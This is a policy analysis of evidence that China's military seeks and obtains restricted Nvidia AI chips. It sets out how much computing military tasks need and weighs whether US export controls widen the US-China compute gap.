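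Not all of these records are evidence that the PLA evaded the controls. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so some of the 177 records may predate the October 2022 ban. The 70 records for the A800 come from the year or so when Nvidia could sell that chip to most Chinese buyers without a licence. Requests for the H100 and H800 after October 2023 are better evidence, because by then both chips were restricted.

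Some of the records show awarded contracts, not just tenders. The National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a contract worth 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 linked computers, or nodes. The PLA's logistics force awarded a 20-million-yuan contract for GPU time from a commercial computing company.

An award can also be very small or go unfilled. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* describes a military intelligence unit in Nanjing that ordered four Nvidia workstations as part of a construction contract. In another case, a Chinese company, Sitonholy, won a bid in 2022 to supply accelerators to a cyber unit, but the records don't show whether it delivered them. The United States sanctioned Sitonholy in 2024 for acquiring American goods to support the PLA, which makes delivery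 more likely but doesn't confirm it.

Costello said the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. But The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), which quoted the remark, also reported that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver chips, not final delivery. The demand is beyond dispute, but delivery is an inference, though a reasonable one, especially for awards.

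People repeating the findings can easily lose the distinction between trying to buy chips and buying them, even without lying. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, first wrote in a policy brief that the PLA had "sought to purchase" Nvidia chips, then two sentences later that it had "continued to purchase" them (FDD 2026).

WireScreen's most useful evidence may be about tenders that failed. After the controls of 2022 and 2023, the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the PLA's cyber force, could not complete some of its tenders for American chips and had to relist them in another form. Costello told The New York Times that military buyers lowered some technical requirements, found new kinds of supplier and took about a year to adapt. This is evidence of denial, which is usually the hardest link to support. It suggests that the controls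 caused delay and expense, but not that they harmed any military project.

### Universities that bought restricted chips

In November 2026, the Reuters investigation *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026) reported chip purchases by universities on the Entity List. A purchase is closer to proof of access than a tender is. The investigation reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records from that year, including an award notice from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles. The university had bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan (about $123,000).

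The two chips were for the university's management school. A buyer's military ties are not evidence of how a particular chip is used, though these two might still have ended up in missile research. The university's rental contracts are more suggestive. Its cybersecurity school rented servers with H200s for seven months to adapt and train AI models. Another institute rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow, which engineers need to do when designing missiles, but also bridges and airliners.

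In one of its contracts, the cybersecurity school paid 441,700 yuan to rent a server with eight H200s for seven months, almost exactly what the management school paid for one chip. The rent was about 11 yuan per chip-hour, close to the 10 yuan that Reuters found in another notice for the older H800. If the PLA can rent chips at ordinary commercial prices, a count of the chips it owns will understate its access.

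Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026) relays a CNN finding that at least six universities on the American blacklist had reported buying restricted Nvidia chips in recent years. Two with known military ties had done so in the previous few months. Earlier in the year, Reuters found four universities buying servers with restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers*. One of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology, works on missiles and satellites and had bought a server with eight A100s.

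These reports are strong evidence that restricted chips are on sale in China, but not quite proof that each order arrived. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier for Two Nvidia H200* (2026) points out that the notice for the two H200s confirms neither their delivery nor their origin. The chips could have been smuggled or diverted from the licensed sales that began that year. Baptista notes that Chinese law requires purchasing agencies to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner. That makes an award better evidence than a tender, if the agencies do check. Some of the suppliers WireScreen traced had a single employee, which is a reason for doubt.

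A wider search of universities found mostly civilian purposes. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, that universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. The stated purposes in its examples include medical AI, a smart classroom and the remote control of a container terminal, though the last was a tender with no award yet. C4ADS reports that most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry, but a university that does some work for a shipbuilder also teaches students and treats patients.

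The next table sorts the studies by stage.

| Study | Requests | Awards or reported purchases | Deliveries shown | Military use shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2022 | not counted separately | 24 contracts, 97 chips | none | none |
| Probasco and colleagues | more than 9,000, mostly not for chips | not counted | none | none |
| McFaul and Bresnick | "hundreds" for American AI hardware | not counted | none | none |
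| WireScreen | more than 540 records naming a chip, some of them awards | at least 4 described | none | none |
| C4ADS | at least 1 | at least 56 chips | none | none |
| Baptista | not counted | at least 13 purchases or rentals | none | none |

The rows can't be added together, because the studies overlap and count different things. The empty columns don't mean that nothing was delivered, because procurement platforms exist to find suppliers and an army has no reason to post receipts there.

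An older investigation came closer to showing military use. In 2024 C4ADS searched more than 100,000 procurement documents for *The New York Times* and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted chips after October 2022. According to The Decoder, the newspaper found that Chinese researchers had used banned chips in work on nuclear weapons, torpedoes and stealth fighters. This is evidence that the chips were used in weapons research, though it doesn't show that the research led to better weapons.

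### A few dozen chips, or a few thousand

In reply to these findings, Nvidia says the PLA would not rely on American chips, just as the American military would not rely on Chinese ones. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

There is some evidence that the PLA is turning to domestic chips. Chinese regulations encourage the military to buy domestic technology, and Taipei Times (2025) carried a Reuters review of tenders and patents that found PLA affiliates both seeking and using Huawei chips. In 2020, CSET could find no orders for Chinese designs. But some PLA units have relisted failed tenders for foreign chips, which they would have little reason to do if the military had millions of chips to spare. These units evidently still preferred Nvidia's chips, perhaps because their software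 already ran on them.

Rizzo also replied that advanced AI systems typically run on networks of 100,000 chips or more, far more than the PLA had requested. Nvidia told The Wire China that it was silly to suggest the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs".

The 474-node cluster is the largest contract WireScreen found, so it is a fair test of that reply. WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the type of chip or the number in each node. With eight chips per node, which is typical for an AI server, the cluster would have 3,792 chips. That is about 3.8% of 100,000, but far more than a few dozen.

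The contract price gives a rough check on the assumption. It works out to about 835,000 yuan per node. In 2026 one Chinese buyer paid 484,800 yuan for six A100s, or 80,800 each, and another paid 769,800 yuan for three H100s, or 256,600 each. At those prices, eight A100s would cost about 646,000 yuan, leaving a plausible amount for the rest of the node, but eight H100s would cost more than two million. The budget would cover at most three H100s per node, or 1,422 in the whole cluster. Prices may have been different when the university signed the contract. If the nodes held only ordinary processors, the cluster would contain no AI chips.

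Whether a few thousand chips are too few depends on the task:

| Task | Chips involved |
|---|---|
| Running a published model with 70 billion weights | 2 or more H100s |
| Adapting a model, as in Northwestern Polytechnical's contracts | 8 H200s per server |
| Structural and fluid simulation at the same university | at least 24 A100s |
| Password cracking, in a PLA tender of January 2024 | 4 servers of A100s, so 32 chips at 8 per server |
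| Training DeepSeek's V3 model in 2024 | 2,048 H800s, by DeepSeek's account |
| A leading AI system, by Nvidia's account | 100,000 or more |

Nvidia's figure is about right for training the best models in the world, but none of the military tenders described here was for that. The password-cracking unit wanted its servers to run hashcat, a program that tries huge numbers of possible passwords. Each chip can test its own share of the passwords, so 32 chips are useful even without a cluster of 100,000. Training is also possible with far fewer than 100,000 chips. A cluster of 3,792 A100s could probably repeat DeepSeek's 2024 training run within months, although the resulting model would be well behind the best ones of late 2026.

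The small quantities weaken the case for restriction, even though they don't show that the chips are useless to the PLA. A country can smuggle, rent or replace a few dozen chips much more easily than 100,000. Restrictions are least likely to prevent the tasks for which the PLA most plainly seeks Nvidia chips. Procurement records can't show how much those tasks matter in battle.

### How much a tender should change anyone's mind

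Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how far evidence should shift a belief. The new odds that a claim is true equal the old odds multiplied by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that PLA units regularly get restricted Nvidia chips. The odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. The analyst then reads a tender for H100s and judges that such a tender is ten times as likely if PLA units regularly get these chips as if they don't. The odds rise to 0.43 × 10 = 4.3, which is a probability of 4.3 ÷ 5.3, or about 81%.

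Suppose the analyst also gives a 30% chance that the chips make the PLA noticeably better at some military task. The same tender is weak evidence of this, because a laboratory would ask for the chips if it expected them to help, whether or not they later did. Laboratories usually know something about their own needs, so the tender might be 1.2 times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 1.2 raises them from 0.43 to about 0.51, and the probability from 30% to about 34%.

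After reading a single tender, an analyst who doubted that the PLA had access to American chips may be nearly confident that it does, but the tender barely changes the estimate of how much those chips help. Concluding from it that American chips are strengthening the PLA mistakes evidence of access for evidence of effect.

A ratio of ten may also overstate how strongly a tender indicates access. When the Jiangnan Institute failed to get its chips, it relisted its tenders, so failure can produce more tenders than success. If the true ratio is two, the probability of access rises only to 46%. An award should be stronger evidence of access than a tender, and a confirmed delivery would be nearly conclusive.

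### Why hundreds of tenders are not hundreds of proofs

Repeating the multiplication for each of WireScreen's 540 records can overstate the evidence. Three tenders, each with a likelihood ratio of ten, would raise the probability of access to 99.8%. Twenty tenders, each with a ratio of 1.2, would raise the probability of a military effect from 30% to 94%, even though none contained a measurement of one.

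Multiplying the likelihood ratios like this is valid only if the tenders are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, seeing one tender does not change the probability of seeing another. These tenders have common causes, so they are not independent. PLA leaders want their units to adopt AI, and engineers across China know Nvidia's software, which would lead to hundreds of tenders even if every supplier failed to deliver. Once we know from the first few tenders that the PLA wants the chips, the next hundred are almost as likely if it can't get them as if it can, so their likelihood ratio is close to one.

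The large number of tenders is still evidence of widespread demand. A single tender could come from one unusual laboratory, but WireScreen found buyers in nearly every branch of the PLA. That rules out the idea that the Chinese military as a whole has lost interest in American chips.

The studies are not independent either. CSET and WireScreen both read public PLA notices from overlapping years, and C4ADS cites WireScreen's data for some of its examples. The articles in *The New York Times* and The Wire China, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips, even post-Washington export controls*, and the FDD brief all describe the same WireScreen report. A reader who saw all four might think that four sources had confirmed the claim.

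Evidence from sources other than procurement records adds much more. On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang had strong commercial reasons to deny this, and he was not relying on PLA tenders. Prosecutors have also brought smuggling cases, including one that accuses a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro of a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company (Fortune, 2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

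All of this makes it more likely that a PLA unit with money could find a supplier. But smugglers mostly sell to whoever pays, and Huang's testimony was about China as a whole. The Wire China cites an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, that smugglers brought about 140,000 American chips into China in 2024. Even if the estimate is right, the PLA's share could be large or tiny. Researchers have counted only a very small fraction of that total in public notices, and they can't tell from the notices whether the PLA bought few of the rest or didn't advertise its purchases.

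### What each source has to gain

WireScreen sells access to the kind of data its report uses, so a finding that such data exposes a major security problem also advertises its product. Nvidia would earn billions from looser rules. The CSET researchers don't sell chips or data, but they favour restrictions. McFaul and Bresnick accepted that tighter restrictions may be costly for industry but argued that "inaction risks far graver consequences" for American security. C4ADS wants stricter enforcement.

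These interests have probably affected the wording more than the counts. A rival could check WireScreen's figure of 177 records for the A100 and embarrass the company if it were wrong. Words like "acquiring" and "irrefutably" are harder to check. CSET's 2022 study also found the PLA buying American chips, but it opposed an embargo on the grounds that this would alienate allies and damage the American chip industry. It recommended controls based on a chip's features, an approach the Bureau adopted that October.

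But outsiders can't easily check the documents. Probasco and colleagues did not cite their source documents because the documents were sensitive and no longer online, but invited readers to ask about them. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) gives the full analysis only to readers who request it. Neither practice is sinister, but publishing tables of the tenders, with dates, chips and outcomes, would let Nvidia's engineers and independent researchers look for mistakes.

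Such tables would also make the argument about controls easier to test. At present, a supporter of restrictions can cite failed tenders as proof that the controls work and successful ones as proof that they need tightening. Nvidia can treat small orders as proof that the PLA doesn't need its chips, and would be unlikely to accept large ones as a reason to stop selling. A yearly count of Nvidia and Huawei chips in PLA tenders would be harder to explain away. If Huawei's share rose while failed tenders became rarer, Nvidia's claim about domestic chips would look stronger. If units kept asking for Nvidia chips and failing to get them, the controls would seem to be denying the PLA chips it couldn't replace.

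### Hidden and misleading notices

The PLA must know by now that American researchers read its tenders, and there are signs that it already hides some purchases. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found buyers whose names had been removed from official procurement data, which usually indicates a sensitive state organisation. WireScreen found military units asking for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon and Inspur, so that the orders looked like domestic purchases. A search for Nvidia's name would miss some of these orders.

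Chinese military units may have been hiding American chips from Beijing as much as from Washington. An officer who has to buy domestic equipment but wants Nvidia's software has a good reason to order a Chinese machine with an American chip in it. This kind of concealment would have begun even if no foreigners read the procurement records, and it means that counts of the chips named in those records are probably too low.

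China could also publish notices to mislead. Its government would like Washington to think that the PLA has no use for American chips, so it has more reason to advertise orders for Huawei chips than to invent orders for Nvidia chips. Faking many tenders would be awkward, since real companies would spend time and money bidding for them. Older records are the least suspect, particularly those from before 2022, when CSET's first study showed that Americans were reading them. A sudden run of well-publicised Huawei tenders in 2027 would deserve more caution.

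If tenders for Nvidia chips disappear, the PLA may have stopped buying the chips or only stopped advertising for them. Hidden use should leave traces elsewhere, such as military research papers that report results from Nvidia chips, patents that describe the hardware, or job advertisements for engineers who know Nvidia's software.

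## Whether more computing power gives a military advantage, and whether restrictions reduce it

Procurement records can't show whether Nvidia chips make the PLA noticeably better at anything, or how much better it would be without the restrictions. The evidence on both questions is mostly indirect, and thinner than the evidence on whether the PLA can get the chips.

### How much computing each military use needs

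The Bureau of Industry and Security did not say how much computing power each military use it listed requires, so the amounts in the table are rough estimates. Several come from simple arithmetic on published chip speeds and could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

| Use | To develop it | To run it | Would older or Chinese chips do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating weapons | test data matter more than chips | a Chinese supercomputer of 2016 had the 64-bit speed of 2,000–4,000 H100s | Yes |
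| Finding objects in satellite images | a few chips for days | one chip from 2017 could search Taiwan in about 40 minutes | Yes |
| Flying drones | one gaming GPU for 50 minutes, for a single racing drone | a small chip on the drone | Yes for one drone, unclear for a large swarm |
| Language models for staff work | about 2,000 H800s for DeepSeek's V3, or none if somebody else publishes the model | from one chip to one server per copy | Yes to run them, with difficulty to train them |
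| Finding flaws in software | as many chips as the best models need | as many as the attacker can get | Only partly |

Weapons simulation mostly needs 64-bit calculations, and China has been able to do these without Nvidia for a decade. In June 2016, the year after the Bureau put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List, Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese machine with Chinese-designed processors, topped the Top500 ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nvidia, meanwhile, has been reducing its chips' 64-bit speed to make room for AI calculations. By its own specifications, a server with eight B300 chips does about 10 trillion 64-bit calculations a second, a thirtieth of what the earlier B200 server does. Keeping the newest AI chips from a weapons laboratory therefore does little to slow this kind of work. However, engineers could still use the chips to train an AI model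 to imitate a slow simulation, then use the model to try thousands of designs quickly.

Image analysis also needs less computing power than people might expect. Suppose the PLA wanted to search a satellite picture of all of Taiwan, about 36,000 square kilometres, for aircraft and vehicles. If each pixel is half a metre across, the picture has about 144 billion pixels, or 350,000 tiles of 640 by 640 pixels. A large, freely available detection model needs roughly 250 billion operations per tile, so the search takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ operations. Nvidia's V100, a chip from 2017, could do that in about 40 minutes at 30% of its top speed.

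Processing live video takes more computing power, but still only a small cluster. A thousand drones, each sending 30 small frames a second, would need about 25 H100s, or about 500 if the frames were in 4K. The harder problems are getting enough labelled pictures of the right equipment, telling decoys from real targets, and waiting for the next satellite to pass.

The best-documented result for drones comes from racing. In *Champion-Level Drone Racing Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Elia Kaufmann and colleagues (2023) trained a program in simulation for 50 minutes on one workstation with a gaming GPU. Running on a small chip aboard the drone, it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. A racing drone knows the course and nobody jams its sensors, so the result can't show how much computing it would take to coordinate the swarm of more than 80 aircraft that the PLA has asked for.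 Training many drones together in realistic simulations could take far more computing, but the drones would still carry small chips because of weight and battery limits.

Language models for staff work, such as summarising reports and drafting orders, take a lot of computing power to train but little to run. To produce each word or part of a word, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, puts Nvidia's B300 at 6.75 times the arithmetic speed of Huawei's Ascend 950DT but only twice its memory speed. A model with 70 billion weights stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. At 4,000 gigabytes a second, the Huawei chip could read the model 57 times a second, and so produce at most 57 words or word-parts a second for one user. The B300 could produce at most 114, but both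 speeds are faster than an officer can read.

More computing power most plausibly matters in cyber operations. Cracking passwords needs few chips, but an AI model that looks for unknown software flaws can use as many as it gets, because a hundred copies can search a hundred programs at once. A weaker model, however, may never find the hardest flaws, no matter how many copies run. The American government already treats some models as dangerous in themselves. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* notes that in 2026 the Trump administration restricted foreign access to the most advanced models of Anthropic, an American AI company.

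Most of these uses need so few chips that restrictions can't plausibly prevent them. Any large effect would therefore have to be on cyber operations, swarms, or the quality of the models that Chinese companies train and the PLA then adopts.

### A thousand targets in a day

The best-known evidence from war is the American military's use of Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026.

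This shows that a military using AI can hit targets very quickly, but it is weaker evidence that the AI caused the speed. Planners can spend years preparing a list of fixed targets before a war, and the number of aircraft and missiles also limits how many targets a military can hit in a day. To isolate Maven's contribution, an analyst would need a similar campaign without it, or records of how long each step took.

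Even a large gain in one step may shorten the whole process only a little. Suppose that analysing the intelligence takes four hours, approval takes two and the flight takes six. If AI made the analysis ten times faster, the total would fall from 12 hours to 8.4. If an embargo then halved the available computing power, the analysis would take 48 minutes instead of 24, and the total would be 8.8 hours. The embargo would remove only 0.4 of the 3.6 hours that AI had saved.

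Speed can't fix outdated information, and a strike in the same war may be an example. It killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Newsweek describes press reports, citing American officials, that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the press reports are right, more chips would not have updated the information about the building. A faster process also leaves people less time to notice such a mistake.

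The campaign also does not show how much AI would help against a capable opponent, because Iran was much the weaker side. In a war over Taiwan, each side would jam the other's communications, set out decoys, move its launchers and attack satellites. Fast analysis might help more in such a war, because a mobile launcher may be gone in twenty minutes, or it might help less, because the computers would receive worse data.

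Maven does support one part of the case for restriction. McFaul and Bresnick expect the PLA to get its best AI from commercial laboratories, and the Pentagon apparently did the same for Maven. The Next Web reported in June that the system was running Claude, Anthropic's commercial model, at the time.

### When the lead itself is the advantage

Some supporters of restriction worry most about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, rather than any use on the Bureau's list. *Recursive Self-Denial*, by Rhodium Group, a research firm that studies China, sets out the disagreement. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls think the first country to reach full self-improvement could gain a decisive lead, perhaps within months. Huang and others see self-improvement as one more step in ordinary AI development, with effects that spread gradually.

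If progress is gradual, a PLA that is a year behind in AI is somewhat worse at some tasks, but if there is a threshold, being even a few months behind could be decisive. In the rule p × L × r > C, supporters of the threshold view are arguing that the loss, L, would be very large. They still have to estimate p, which includes the chance that a lead in AI research turns into usable weapons before a rival catches up. Nuclear weapons already deter attacks between the United States and China, and a better model would have to overcome that deterrence to give a decisive advantage.

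Feith makes a less dramatic version of the argument in *AI American Dream*, testimony to Congress in June 2026. Advanced AI increasingly rewards scale, Feith argues, so the side with more computing power can train larger models, run more experiments and deploy more systems. That is a good reason to expect better AI, but it doesn't establish how much an army gains from it.

Arguments about a fixed task, such as searching images of Taiwan, depend on whether China has enough chips to do it, while arguments about a race depend on the ratio of the two countries' chips.

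### Measuring the gap

Nobody has a complete count of the world's AI chips, so analysts estimate the total in several ways. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) catalogues about 500 large systems from public records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates who bought the leading chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a third method, which uses customs records and domestic production to work out where chips ended up.

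| Source and measure | United States | China | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues: performance of known AI supercomputers, March 2025 | about 75% | 15% | 80–90% of the world's capacity |
| Epoch AI: computing power owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | not given here | just over 5% | smuggled chips |
| Epoch AI: computing power received since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | who uses the chips remotely |

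The first row implies an American lead of about five times, and the last row a lead of about seven times. The Chinese figures are probably too low, since the Federal Reserve (2026) warns that counts of verified Chinese systems are lower bounds. Counts by location also assign chips to the country they are in, so if a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, the chips there count as Malaysian.

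*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the China newsletter ChinaTalk, tried to include rented capacity. One analyst added up chip shipments, reports of smuggling, domestic production and access to Western cloud services, and estimated that China had access to the computing power of about 2.7 million H100s. A colleague estimated how much computing China's AI workloads need and got 2.8 million. The two had not shared their numbers beforehand, which makes the match more impressive, but the colleague admitted to a good deal of guessing and thought both might be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

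All these methods put China well behind, but with far more computing power than most of the military tasks in the first table need. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia holds Huawei chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American AI data centre, but about forty times the on-paper computing power of the cluster that trained DeepSeek's V3.

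### Can China make its own chips?

If Chinese companies could make all the chips they wanted, refusing to sell them American ones would achieve little. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make the equivalent of 880,000 H100 chips and Nvidia the equivalent of 23 million. Huawei's output would be under 4% of Nvidia's, or at most 6% if the uncertainties are all resolved in Huawei's favour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* estimates a similar share, 4%, even on the generous assumption that Huawei makes two million chips this year.

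SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that if SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, gave Huawei all its advanced capacity, it could make tens of millions of AI dies a year, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. This seems to contradict the earlier estimate completely, but both can be roughly right because a die also needs high-bandwidth memory to become a fast AI chip, and Chinese companies make little of it. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and another 750,000 use slower memory. Without any foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

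Much of this shortage comes from American controls on memory and chipmaking equipment, which are separate from the ban on selling finished AI chips. Evidence that China can't make enough chips directly supports the equipment controls. It also supports the chip ban, but indirectly, by showing that Chinese buyers have no easy substitute.

The licences of 2025 and 2026 show how much changing the ban could matter. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so if all of the roughly 580,000 approved H200s had arrived, they would have added computing power equal to two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026.

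### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Buyers who can't get a licence can turn to smugglers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It puts the number between 290,000 and 1.6 million with 90% confidence.

The smuggling estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with publicly alleged cases of chips going missing on the way to legitimate customers, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then subtracts for allegations that might be false and adds for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by how much each might sell in a year.

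The estimate depends heavily on what share of the smuggled chips investigators have found. The true total is 1.25 times the known amount if they have found 80%, and ten times if they have found 10%. The middle guess of 25% comes partly from detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, involving Supermicro and the Singaporean company Megaspeed, make up nearly 90% of the alleged total, and neither had been proved in court when the estimate appeared.

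Earlier estimates by the Center for a New American Security and ChinaTalk fall in a similar range, but the agreement adds limited support because ChinaTalk started from the center's figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the center's method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. About $3 billion of those imports is therefore missing from Malaysia's records.

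Smuggling on this scale means that the controls fail to stop many chips, but they may still have some effect. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. That markup is a large expense for a company that wants 50,000 chips but a minor one for a PLA laboratory that wants sixteen.

Renting is cheaper and, until November 2026, was usually legal. The new rule on remote access targets this route. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) cites a Reuters review that found more than $3 billion of Chinese computing projects using restricted Nvidia chips, so Chinese buyers evidently had several ways to access them.

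### How much of the gap the controls explain

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) that the gap is substantial and largely due to the controls, and this is still the firmest official answer. The commissioners also found, as Stan reported, that China trailed in advanced manufacturing, memory, chipmaking tools and CUDA, the software that engineers use to program Nvidia's chips.

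The controls plausibly explain most of the gap, but lack of money and Beijing's own policy also limit China's purchases. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI, so they could not have matched American spending even in a free market. Their revenue may be low partly because they have too few chips to serve customers. Chinese technology companies that obey both governments can't use H200s anywhere, because American rules require H200s sold to Chinese customers to stay in China and Beijing has told the companies to use Nvidia hardware only abroad, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

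Evidence from inside Chinese companies is rarer and more useful. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all access to overseas computing. The new rule could force a rival, Z.AI, to delay its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, into 2027.

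Both reports come from anonymous sources and describe expectations. Z.AI's delay also has another cause. American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and one source said this had already held up GLM-5.5. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, distillation may have hidden some of the damage from the chip controls. Now that access to chips and distillation are both being restricted, observers could easily credit the chip controls for a slowdown at Chinese laboratories that the distillation safeguards partly caused.

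Slower model releases would affect the PLA only after some time. A six-month delay in one company's releases will hardly affect a unit that takes two years to test a model and build it into its systems, and the unit can switch to another published model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers with ties to the PLA had adapted an early version of Llama, a model published by the American company Meta, for military use.

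### The case that controls don't work

Critics of the controls point first to the growth of Chinese chipmakers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that these companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips as Beijing pushed data centres to buy from them. The investment firm Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%.

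Chip output is a better measure than market share of whether China has replaced the chips it lost. If Nvidia sells 66 of every 100 chips in China and local companies sell 34, a US ban on Nvidia's sales raises the local share to 100% even if local companies make no more chips. Chinese buyers then have 34 chips instead of 100. Huawei's output is growing fast, from about 800,000 chips in 2025 to 1.5 million in 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, but from a very low base.

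It is also unclear how well Chinese chips can train the best models. DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips. Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, and that Huawei did not specify which stages used its hardware. Running the long first stage on Huawei chips would be a much larger achievement than running the lighter stages that follow.

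A stronger objection is that good models need less and less computing power to train and run. This is convincing for fixed tasks, such as drafting orders, but much less so for a race to build the best model. Z.AI says that a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, match models three or four times its size. If a military task needs a certain quality of model, each such improvement reduces the number of chips required, and no embargo can stop the trend. In a race, however, American laboratories can use the same methods, and a method that halves the computing needed for everyone does not change the ratio of computing power between the two countries.

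Other critics argue that widespread use matters more than having the best model. *Two Loops* (2026), by a staff working group of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, warns that even successful controls on training may not stop China from gaining an advantage by using AI throughout its factories, which produce data that improve the next systems. An army could learn in the same way by giving ordinary units cheap models and seeing what works. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) agrees that China is concentrating on using AI widely, but attributes this largely to the controls. If so, the controls have changed Chinese behaviour, but not necessarily in a way that weakens the PLA.

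### Estimating a world without controls

Analysts can only estimate how much computing power China would have had without the export controls. The controls have been in place since October 2022, and Chinese companies, the Chinese government and Nvidia have all changed their plans in response.

One way to estimate how much computing power the controls have denied China is to project its past share of Nvidia's sales forward. In November 2023 Nvidia told investors that China and the other places affected by the controls had usually accounted for 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. If China alone had bought 20% of Nvidia's output in 2026, it would have received 4.6 million H100-equivalents, about five times what Huawei is making. If its companies could have afforded only a tenth of Nvidia's output, they would have received 2.3 million. In either case Huawei would probably have sold less, and American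 companies would have had fewer Nvidia chips. This method suggests that the controls have deprived China of a lot of computing power, but the result depends on a share from before the AI boom.

Rhodium Group modelled how much computing power would be installed in the United States in 2030, and how much would be available to Chinese firms, under different policies. Under a looser policy, Chinese firms would rent chips through American cloud providers. Under a stricter one, the United States would stop smuggling and remote access and withdraw the H200 licences. The table shows how many times larger the American total would be under each policy.

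| | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter policy | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese output would grow at the same rate under both policies, the stricter policy widens the gap from 5 times to 17 with slow growth, or from 3 times to 5 with fast growth. But Huang argues that tighter controls speed up China's drive to make its own chips. If the stricter policy turned slow growth into fast growth, it would leave the 2030 gap unchanged at 5 times.

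The dispute is therefore partly about what Beijing would do if Washington relaxed its controls. Beijing's limits on imports of H20s and H200s suggest that it wants its own chip industry regardless. That makes it more reasonable to compare the policies at the same rate of growth, which favours the controls. Even so, people who expect a threshold in the next few years will care more about the gap in 2027, when the American lead reaches 12 times in the stricter case, than about the gap in 2030. Under the looser policy, the United States can also cut off a rented chip at any time, an advantage that the ratio leaves out.

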